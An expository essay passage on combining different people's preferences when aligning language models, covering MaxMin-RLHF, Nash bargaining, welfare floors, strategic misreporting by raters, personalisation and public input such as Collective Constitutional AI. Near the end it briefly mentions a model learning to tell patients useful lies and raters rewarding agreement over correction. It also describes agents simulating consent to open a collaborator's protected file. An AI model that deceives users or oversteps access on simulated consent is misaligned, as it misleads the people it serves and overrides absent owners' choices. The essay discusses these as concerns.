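Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons before it fits a reward, so developers can't tell whether a 57% win rate comes from a divided population or from people who hardly care. If they record who made each comparison, they can estimate a separate reward for each person or group. They still have to choose a rule for combining these rewards, but they can state which one they use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the rule more explicit, but adds that some of this work exists only in preprints and isn't settled practice.

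### Three objectives

Suppose developers have fitted a reward model for each group. Let V₁ be the average score that the first group's reward model gives to the language model's answers, n₁ that group's share of users and d₁ its fallback, and likewise for the other groups. The sum, maximin and the Nash solution then give three training objectives:

| Rule | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Average utility | n₁V₁ + n₂V₂ + … |
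| Worst-off group | The smallest of V₁, V₂, … |
| Product of gains | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) × … |

Developers can combine any of these with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

We can compare the objectives using the earlier example in which 60% of users value answer y at 0.3 and z at 0, while the other 40% value y at 0 and z at 0.6. If there is no penalty and both fallbacks are 0, the results are:

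| Rule | Chance of giving y | Utility of the 60% | Utility of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF (β of 10, strong optimisation) | 100% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Average utility | 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Worst-off group | 67% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Product of gains | 50% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The product here counts each group as one negotiator, regardless of size. Raising each group's gain to the power of its share of users increases the chance of y to 60%.

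Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the worst-off-group objective in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. Their method learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the method's answers scored worse for a minority as that minority's share of the data fell, probably because a small group supplies few comparisons and its reward model is therefore inaccurate. The paper proposes a successor that uses a representation shared by all the groups, which lets the majority's comparisons help estimate the minority's rewards.

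Comparisons also don't determine the zero of each group's scale, so adding 0.3 to every score for the 40% would fit their choices equally well. The 40% would then score at least 0.3 whatever the model did, and the 60% can't score more than 0.3, so MaxMin would always give y. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero, such as each group's score for the reference model's answers. The rule then maximises the smallest gain over that baseline, like the egalitarian bargaining solution, and the result depends on the baseline chosen.

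Maximizing the product of gains selects the same option whatever zero or unit each person's scale uses, though it too needs a fallback from which to measure gains. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list one such method, Pessimistic Nash Bargaining (Zhong and colleagues, 2024), among several that combine groups' utilities. They think these methods improve fairness and make it harder for one group to dominate, but that the results depend heavily on the chosen welfare function.

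*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies Nash bargaining to several reward objectives instead of to people. At each training step, each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that would raise it fastest. The algorithm looks for a weighted sum of these gradients in which each objective's weight is the inverse of its own gain from the step, as in the Nash solution. The fallback is the current model, which changes during training, so the bargaining starts again at every step and the final model can depend on where training began.

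### Why a second comparison helps

Halpern and colleagues compare two answers with the same average utility. The first is worth 2 to everyone, while the second is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. For one person from each half, the product of utilities is higher for the first answer (2 × 2 = 4) than for the second (3 × 1 = 3). But if each person compares the two answers once, each answer wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

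Asking each person for a second comparison helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one, because it shows whether the same people keep choosing the same way. When β is 10, y wins 57% of comparisons in our divided population, but it would also win 57% in a uniform population where everybody gained about 0.03 from y. If each person compares two pairs of answers that differ in the same way, about 54% of people in the divided population choose the y-like answer both times, compared with about 33% in the uniform population.

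One comparison per person reveals the average of people's choice probabilities. Two comparisons per person also reveal the average of the squared probabilities, and therefore how much the probabilities vary between people. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, if utilities are linear and some mild conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Developers can then optimise any welfare function. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time someone takes to decide may indicate how much they care.

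Repeated comparisons still can't distinguish a careless rater from one who doesn't care much.

### The set of possible welfare effects

Once developers have estimated each person's utility, they have to find the model that does best under their chosen rule. This is difficult because people's welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, simplify the problem by working with the model's effects on people instead of its parameters.

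They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, and that the model always chooses between two answers. A person's welfare is the average, over all the questions the model faces, of

(utility of the first answer − utility of the second) × (chance of giving the first − 1/2).

A model that picks at random gives everyone a welfare of 0, so anyone with negative welfare would be better off with random answers.

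Because utilities are linear, we can calculate everyone's welfare from one list of numbers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact. The list records how far the model's choices shift each feature from its average under random choice. A person's welfare is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

The set of possible impacts is convex. If one model gives an answer 90% of the time and another 30%, a third can give it 60% of the time, and its impact lies halfway between theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have any impact inside the set and come as close as we like to any impact on its edge. We can therefore find the highest weighted sum as we did for A and B's computer time.

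Suppose half of all questions offer a funny answer and a plain one, and the other half offer a detailed answer and a short one. Let h be 1 if the model always gives the funny answer, −1 if it always gives the plain one and 0 if it gives each equally often. Let d measure detail in the same way. The possible impacts form a square, and in convenient units three users have these welfare functions:

- Dana: 3h + d
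- Eli: 2h + d
- Fay: −4h + 2d

The total is h + 4d, so maximizing a sum with equal weights makes every answer as funny and as detailed as possible. Fay's welfare is then −2.

A welfare floor requires each person's welfare to be at least some chosen number. If the floor is 0 and d is 1, Fay's welfare of 2 − 4h can't be negative, so h can be at most 1/2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under a floor also maximises a weighted sum in which the people who need protection get extra weight. Here Fay's weight rises from 1 to 1.25. The weighted sum becomes 4.5d, which doesn't depend on h, so the floor determines how funny the model is. The extra 0.25 is also the amount by which total welfare falls when Fay's floor rises by one unit.

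We can compare these results with a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers:

| Rule | h | Dana | Eli | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Sum with a floor of 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 |
| Sum with the highest possible floor | 1/6 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.17 |

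The last row is the MaxMin result. Developers can therefore move gradually from the utilitarian sum to maximin by raising the floor from −2 to 1.33. They can also set the floor at what each person would get under a random dictatorship, or limit each person's loss to a fraction of the most that person could gain.

Another constraint, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, allows people to lose something if the group gains enough. In one version, nobody may lose more than the rise in average welfare. Starting from random answers, this would allow h to reach 0.91, where Fay loses 1.64 and average welfare rises by the same amount. If people have no public spirit, the constraint becomes the no-loss rule.

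A strict floor can also prevent large gains for other people. Random answers always satisfy a floor of 0. But if two people disagree equally strongly about every question, whatever one gains the other loses, so a floor of 0 keeps both at exactly 0. This gives them a joint veto over any policy that would move either of them from 0, however much everyone else would gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors and weights has a lot of power, and they leave open who that should be. They add that developers already exercise this power in ordinary RLHF when they choose who labels the data.

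### A test on 2,387 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to the Community Alignment dataset, in which people from five countries compared language models' answers. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses, described the answers using 15 features, and estimated how much weight each annotator gave to each feature. They then used these weights to calculate how each rule would affect every annotator.

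Welfare varied widely under ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and the utilitarian sum, and some annotators, whose preferences mostly opposed the model's choices, had negative welfare. Welfare floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose towards 0. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of annotators, which constrained the model and lowered welfare for everyone else.

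The calculations are more convincing about the general pattern than about particular people. The fitted preferences, based on about 57 comparisons per annotator, predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. Adding squared features to the model changed the results somewhat, and annotators' welfare under the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Estimates of each person's effect on others from two random halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.39. A floor protects whoever has the lowest estimated welfare, so some of the welfare that others lose under it may go toward preventing losses that are really errors in the estimates. The researchers also didn't train a language model under each rule, so we don't know how closely a real one would match these results.

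Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone as picking a random labeller for each question and following that labeller's choice. If labellers always choose what they prefer and each is equally likely to label any question, this procedure is a random dictatorship. The result assumes that the questions in training match those in use and that the trained model gives each answer as often as the fitted reward predicts. Stronger optimisation breaks the equivalence because it shifts more probability to the answer with the higher reward.

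### Exaggeration

Linking feedback to people also gives them a clearer reason to misreport it. Suppose the developers use an equally weighted sum and Fay claims that her weight on humour is −6 instead of −4. The reported total is now −h + 4d, so the model always gives plain answers. Fay's real welfare rises from −2 to 6, while Dana's falls to −2 and Eli's to −1. Dana can respond by exaggerating too, and neither has a reason to stop.

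Raters can exaggerate their preferences even if they never report a number. Someone who slightly prefers y, and would normally choose it 60% of the time, can choose it every time. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a rater whose labels are noisy can always gain by exaggerating more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

Floors instead encourage people to hide benefits. If the floor is 0 and Fay is honest, her welfare is 0. If she claims that her weight on detail is only 0.4, she overstates her loss, so the floor limits h to 0.1 and her real welfare is 1.6.

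A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe such rules in terms of menus. Other people's reports determine a person's menu, which is the set of results that person can bring about, and the rule gives them their favourite from it. Since a person's own report can't add anything to their menu, they can't gain by lying.

One way to achieve this is to hold a separate vote on each question and ignore how strongly people feel. Any voting method works if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Voting honestly is then a person's best strategy on each question, and their votes on other questions don't affect its result. Majority voting satisfies this condition, and so does random dictatorship, which gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Developers don't have to run the lottery over people,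 because a single model can reproduce its expected effects, or at least come arbitrarily close.

These rules can't protect people who have much more at stake than others. In the kindergarten example, a majority vote would give four children an extra toy each and let the fifth die, and a random dictatorship would do so 80% of the time. If each child's utility scale runs from death to 1,001 toys, random dictatorship gives a lower expected total utility than a coin toss between the two options.

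Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever weights a random dictatorship gives people, it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare for some preferences, unless only one person's welfare counts. This can happen when one person or a small group cares a great deal about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite.

The actual losses were smaller in the four datasets they examined:

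| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so an 80% to 20% split has a margin of 0.6. Random dictatorship loses more when opinion is more evenly divided, because it then follows each side about half the time, even if one side has more at stake. These figures are reassuring about the worst case, but they rely on preferences estimated from choices. Someone whose life depended on an answer might make the same choices as someone who was merely consistent.

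Other methods allow a little manipulation so that they can use more information. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one by Kleine Buening and colleagues that estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes a median, which makes it approximately strategyproof. An extreme report generally affects a median no more than a moderate report on the same side. Cai and colleagues list other attempts to reward truthful reporting, and treat combining conflicting preferences as a problem of incentives as well as optimisation.

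### Different answers for different users

Dana and Fay wouldn't have to compromise about humour if the model could joke with Dana and be serious with Fay. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user who prefer different answers, each valuing their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. If the model chooses between the answers with the same probabilities for everyone, average utility is 0.5 whatever those probabilities are. If it can recognise each type, it can give everyone their favourite and raise the average to 1.

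Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model just for them. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that assume people's rewards are combinations of a few shared components, so developers can estimate a new user's combination from a handful of choices. They also report a worry that personalised models could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

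Developers can also personalise by group. If nobody belongs to more than one group, they can run Nash learning from human feedback separately for each group. But a user may belong to several groups, such as young people, nurses and Spanish speakers, and can still receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups separately would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations.

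Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which keeps a lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives during training, GLHF combines the lotteries for that user's groups, collects one comparison from the user and updates those lotteries. With enough data, no single lottery would beat the resulting policy by a meaningful margin when comparisons are averaged over any one group.

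This gives each group the same worst-case guarantee, relative to that group's own best lottery, that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give that answer every time, the group can get almost all the utility of its best lottery.

The number of comparisons needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but small groups still need a lot of data. In a set of 10,000 comparisons from randomly chosen users, a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies only about 100. The developers also have to list the groups in advance, and people whose shared interests don't match any listed group get no guarantee of their own.

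Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility it would get from its own best lottery, compared with about 78% under Nash learning. This is good evidence that the method works when tastes differ and everyone can have their own cup. Their other experiment used a language model's ratings of six answers to a single question, so it is weaker evidence about real users.

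### Sets of rewards that match the disagreement

Developers can also preserve disagreement without deciding in advance which groups matter. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues described a method that fits a small set of reward functions and gives each a weight. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight should rank the preferred answer higher.

In the earlier example, 65% of people ranked three answers a, b, c and the other 35% ranked them b, c, a. Two rewards, one for each ranking, with weights of 65% and 35%, match the results for every pair, which no single reward could do.

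A set of rewards can match the percentages in the data and still describe the wrong people. If half of a population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every comparison between two answers splits evenly. The comparisons also split evenly if half rank the answers b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, even though half of this second population puts b last and nobody in the first does.

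The developers must also decide how to use the set of rewards. They can show users several answers, let each user choose a reward, use the rewards to write a statement that many people could accept, or pick a reward at random for each question. Random selection preserves variety but is close to a random dictatorship, so it again does not account for how much people have at stake.

### Choices that affect other people

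Personalisation works best if an answer matters only to the person who receives it. The guarantee for GLHF assumes this, since it measures each user's welfare by the answers that user gets. The assumption is reasonable for humour or length, but it fails in the dispute over satire about religion, where the 60 people want a model to help them and the 40 think it wrong for a model to help anyone with it.

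The developers could give the 60 a model that helps and the 40 a model that refuses. This gives all 100 users what they want only if the developers count just the answers each person receives. The 40 didn't expect to ask for satire themselves, and they object to the model writing it for other people, which it would still do. Personalisation settles the dispute in favour of the 60 by disregarding this objection, as one response to Sen's liberal paradox disregards Prude's.

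Some decisions can't vary between users. In the kidney dataset, people disagreed about which of two patients should get a transplant. There is only one kidney, so a hospital can't follow everyone's view.

A model can also affect people who never use it. If a personalised model helps a user write a convincing scam, the user may be delighted with the answer, but nobody's feedback will include the victim's loss. The developers could estimate such losses separately and include them in a sum, or use a floor to protect potential victims. Either way, the resulting limits would have to apply to every user's version of the model, even if the user rejects them.

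## Compromises people accept, and systems that seek agreement

A limit that applies to every version of a model binds even people who would never have chosen it. Developers could set such limits with a utilitarian sum, a bargaining solution or a vote, but whoever loses can ask why that rule should bind them. One answer is that most people find the rule's compromises fair. Another is that the people affected have agreed to the rule, or would agree if asked.

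### Sums against products

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximize a sum or a product. American adults imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each with different effects on three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waits or journeys for appointments, cut the cost of a visit, or lengthened people's lives.

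In one scenario, an unequal proposal would save one group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while an equal proposal would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. (The remaining proposal was worse on both measures.)

Such conflicts are rare. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product picked different proposals in 162 of 19,657 scenarios. The researchers collected 216 answers to these conflicts for each of four presentations: numbers alone, a bar chart whose areas represent the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represent the product, or both charts. With numbers alone, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With one or both charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum.

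Participants seem to have struggled with the numbers when they had no charts. In scenarios where the sum and the product agreed, only 42% of answers given without charts matched them, and guessing would have produced 33%. With charts, between 64% and 76% matched.

These results don't show that people reject utilitarianism, because the numbers measure dollars, days and years of life, not utility. If each group's utility is the square root of its saving, the equal proposal also has the higher sum of utilities, about 21.4 against 21.1. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. A utilitarian who accepts the diminishing marginal utility of money will therefore often choose the proposal with the highest product.

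Dislike of inequality doesn't fully explain the answers either. Participants favoured the product's proposal over maximin's when the two differed. They also favoured it over those of sums that subtract a penalty for inequality, except at a few penalty sizes where the sum and the product never disagreed.

### Needs and tastes

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) compared a wider range of rules by giving questionnaires to applicants to the Hebrew University. In their best-known problem, Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they value only for a vitamin. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

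Another version replaced the vitamin with taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The respondents chose as follows:

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin (Jones, Smith) | A rule that picks this | Chose it for the vitamin | Chose it for taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | Equal division of the fruit | 8% | 9% |
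| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | Bargaining over the grapefruit only | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | Maximin | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | Nash solution, with equal division as the fallback | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | Utilitarian sum | 2% | 35% |

If a cent's worth of taste counts the same as a milligram of vitamin, the two versions have identical numbers, so any rule that uses only utilities and a fallback must give the same answer to both. But the respondents mostly equalised when health was at stake, and were much more willing to let Jones have all the grapefruit when he merely liked them more.

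They also equalised even when this lowered the total. When Smith's body extracted only 20 milligrams from each fruit, a large majority gave him eight grapefruit and all the avocados, so that both men got 400 milligrams. Maximising the sum would have meant giving Jones every grapefruit, for a total of 1,440 milligrams instead of 800.

### Bargaining for money

Bargaining for oneself is different from judging other people's claims. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) had 150 students bargain in pairs for points worth 25 cents each. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on how much of a good the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay for it. Producing more, up to four units, increased the pair's total points, and payment moved points from the buyer to the seller. If the pair didn't agree, both got nothing.

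Buyers in some sessions had 315 tokens, more than they could need. In others they had 60 or 30, too few to compensate the seller fully for producing four units. Under those limits, producing more gave the buyer more points and the seller fewer. The table gives points for the buyer and then the seller, with the Kalai-Smorodinsky column calculated from the experiment's payoff formulas:

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Average agreement |
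|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.1, 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2, 33.3 | 60.0, 32.2 | 41.7, 41.7 | 42.1, 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4, 19.6 | 56.9, 17.7 | 26.0, 26.0 | 28.1, 25.1 |

The agreements are close to equal gains and far from both other solutions. Steinerberger cites this experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but Duffy and colleagues tested Nash's solution against Kalai's proportional solution, which is the egalitarian solution when the parties have equal bargaining power. They left out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because it responds to the token limit much as Nash's does, so their results count against it too.

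Equality reduced the total here. With 30 tokens, the average pair earned 53 points between them, compared with 74 under the Nash solution. Maximizing the sum of points would have raised the total to about 94, but the buyer would have received all of it.

The design may have encouraged equal splits, since the screen displayed both people's points for every offer and a point was worth the same to each. Because the fallback was zero, the experiment also can't distinguish equal gains from a habit of splitting things evenly. Duffy and colleagues cite another experiment in which many pairs chose an unequal outcome with the highest total over an equal and efficient one. They also report that laboratory experiments have found little support for scale independence, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share. This makes sense if people compare dollars instead of utilities.

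### What a rule's popularity can justify

People's answers favoured a different rule in each of the three studies: maximising a product in the health scenarios, giving equal amounts of a vitamin, and giving buyers and sellers equal points. A designer who wants to follow public opinion therefore has to know what kind of good is at stake and who is asking.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel treat ethical judgements as evidence about justice. They borrow Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we keep revising our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. On this view, a rule that conflicts badly with people's considered judgements is untenable. But they accept that at some point we should trust the theory and reject the judgements that still conflict with it. They want judgements that disinterested people make on reflection, and quick answers to a questionnaire are only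 a rough substitute for these.

The answers also depend on how the question is presented. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while responding. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Moore and colleagues' charts are a milder case. They raised support for the product by at least 13 percentage points. The charts probably helped people understand the options, but whoever decides what counts as a helpful presentation has some influence over the result.

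In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes the more basic objection that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Developers who learn values from data must also decide, on grounds other than the data, whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

Popularity gives a designer a practical reason to prefer a rule, because people are more likely to accept a loss under a rule they consider fair. Economists and AI researchers often add up utilities by default, but if most people prefer another rule, anyone who does this owes them a reason. Still, adopting the rule most people prefer amounts to a majority vote about rules, and the minority can ask why that vote should bind them.

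### Principles instead of totals

Contractualists look for principles that the people affected could agree to under fair conditions. Gabriel argues that the main task for theorists of AI is to find fair principles rather than the true moral theory. People with different moral beliefs should be able to endorse these principles on reflection, so that nobody simply imposes their views on everyone else.

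He warns that developers could favour one moral theory through their choice of training method, before anyone has discussed principles. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its total reward, much as a utilitarian seeks to maximise total happiness. It may be harder to train such a system to respect rights that nobody may trade away.

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. People could build on ideas that already have support across cultures, such as human rights. They could ask what everyone would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Or they could combine their views by voting or another method of social choice, though someone must still pick an aggregation rule.

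Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate norms for each AI system's social role. They argue that current methods confuse a judgement about how a system should behave with a person's overall preferences. One of the 40 opponents of religious satire may wish that nobody wrote it, yet accept that a tool for comedy writers should help with it, and one of the 60 supporters may accept that a tutor for young children should refuse to. If there are many systems with different roles, both groups can agree on norms for each without settling whether religious satire is good.

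This is an attractive way to narrow the dispute, but it doesn't end it. A general-purpose assistant has a very broad role, and the two groups may disagree about what that role includes. Like any bargain, negotiated norms also depend on what each group would get if they reached no agreement.

### Simulating the bargain

Millions of people can't negotiate every action an AI system takes. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that a system should approximate the agreement those people would reach, and spend more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. In ordinary cases, the system follows a rule. When the rule seems to fit badly, the system can simulate a negotiation between the people affected or bring in real people.

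Their example of a rule that fits badly is a ban on noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban serves nobody. A system that understood the rule as an easier substitute for getting the neighbours' agreement could recognise the exception.

They offer one formula for choosing a method. The system should pick the method with the highest expected value of

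Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C,

where Δuᵢ is person i's gain over what they would have without cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method. The product is Nash's, but subtracting a cost from it brings back the problem of units. For A and B, replacing an even split of the machine with the Nash solution raises the product from 0.354 to 0.385. If it costs 0.1 to find that solution, the effort isn't worthwhile. If we multiply B's utilities by ten, the gain rises from about 0.03 to about 0.3, and now the effort is worthwhile, although neither person's preferences have changed.

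Levine and colleagues tested the general idea by prompting four language models. They developed the prompts on 130 cases, then tested the models on 240 cases about AI agents, such as whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule leads to the same decision as simulating a negotiation. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved.

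| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Just give a decision | Reasonable, lower on hard cases | Very short |
| Apply the relevant rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation first | High on easy cases, better than rules on hard ones | In between |

The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from choosing a method first. The experiment shows that prompts can make a model adjust its effort to the case. It provides much weaker evidence that the simulated agreements are right, because the researchers wrote both the cases and the answers, and defined the correct answer as what a negotiation would produce. In the hard cases, everybody gains if the agent breaks the rule. The agent never has to divide a gain between people who want opposite things, which is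 where the bargaining solutions disagree.

A simulation can also misrepresent people who aren't there. The collaborator may have protected the file because it contains the names of people she interviewed in confidence, and a model that lacks this information may predict that she would happily share it. The chance of at least one such error grows with the size of the group. If a model predicts with 95% confidence that each of 20 neighbours would accept the party, and their views are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of them objects.

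Levine and colleagues suggest that a human committee could accept or reject simulated bargains before developers train a model on them. They also suggest that real bargaining is particularly important in new situations with many parties. A committee would catch some mistakes, but it can't consent for the collaborator. Acting on a simulated agreement is easiest to justify when the action is easy to reverse and the absent person can object soon afterwards.

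### Asking people for their agreement

Developers can also ask people directly what they agree on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on short statements, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

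Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The organisers then favoured statements with support in both groups, using a score that roughly multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.45, while one supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49. If the groups are the same size, both statements have 70% support overall, but the score favours the one with more even support, much as the Nash product does.

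About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a small model on each. The two models performed about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. The tests did not measure whether the participants accepted the model's behaviour.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which researchers described in *Science* in 2024, looks for a statement that a small group can endorse. Members first write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the top-ranked statement. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

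The project's 5,734 participants in Britain preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The process simulates a vote, with the important safeguard that the people whose rankings the model predicted can reject the result. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a policy. Five people may all endorse the sentence "the model should respect religious believers" and still disagree about whether the model should write the satire.

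The companies have since used public input mainly as advice. OpenAI compared the views it gathered in its CoVal project with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages where the two differed, but decided itself which changes to adopt. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists five people and the company as its authors.

### Who sets the rule?

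All these procedures depend on choices their participants didn't make. Anthropic's experiment included only Americans, and the Habermas Machine's participants lived in Britain, while people worldwide use the companies' models. Organisers also set the agenda. In the Polis discussion, they supplied the opening statements and removed contributions they judged irrelevant or hateful.

The number of groups also affects which statement scores higher. With two groups, a statement supported by 90% of one group and 55% of the other scores 0.495, just ahead of a statement supported by 70% of both, which scores 0.49. If the software splits the second group into two halves with identical views, the scores become about 0.27 and 0.34, and the order reverses. A fixed threshold also becomes harder to reach with each additional group, because the score is multiplied by another fraction.

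If nearly all participants must agree before a principle enters the constitution, many contested questions will have no agreed answer. The developer then settles these through its own text or training, so this rule can leave the developer with more control than a majority vote would.

People could choose the participants, agenda and threshold through another procedure, but someone would have to design that one too. Some procedures are still better than others. If a company publishes its selection method and scoring rule, lets outsiders recalculate the results with different groups, and explains why it rejected a popular proposal, people have something specific to challenge. Elected legislatures face the same problem, but voters can at least remove their members.

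In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people with bad values may simply endorse those values, even in a fair negotiation. They propose a non-negotiable floor for AI systems: a model should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. People could still choose different styles and legitimate trade-offs above the floor. Unlike a welfare floor, which limits how badly off anyone may be, this floor limits what a model may do.

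The case for the floor is strong when a question has a correct answer. People systematically misjudge matters such as global poverty and vaccination rates, and raters often reward agreement over correction. A model shouldn't report a false vaccination rate because most users believe it. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy by how well a model's forecasts and stated confidence match events, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval. They also treat honesty as a strict limit, because a model optimized only for results might learn to tell patients useful lies.

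Lawfulness is harder to put beyond negotiation. Kazeev and Phan value rules that apply predictably to everyone, without claiming that every law is just. They would have a model obey a law that requires it to omit something, but omit as little as possible and explain the omission where that is legal. In a country that bans blasphemy, a model would then refuse to write some of the satire that the 60 want, while elsewhere it could help or refuse without breaching the floor. Accuracy and honesty don't determine whether it should help in either case, so lawmakers decide or, where no law applies, whoever trains the model does.
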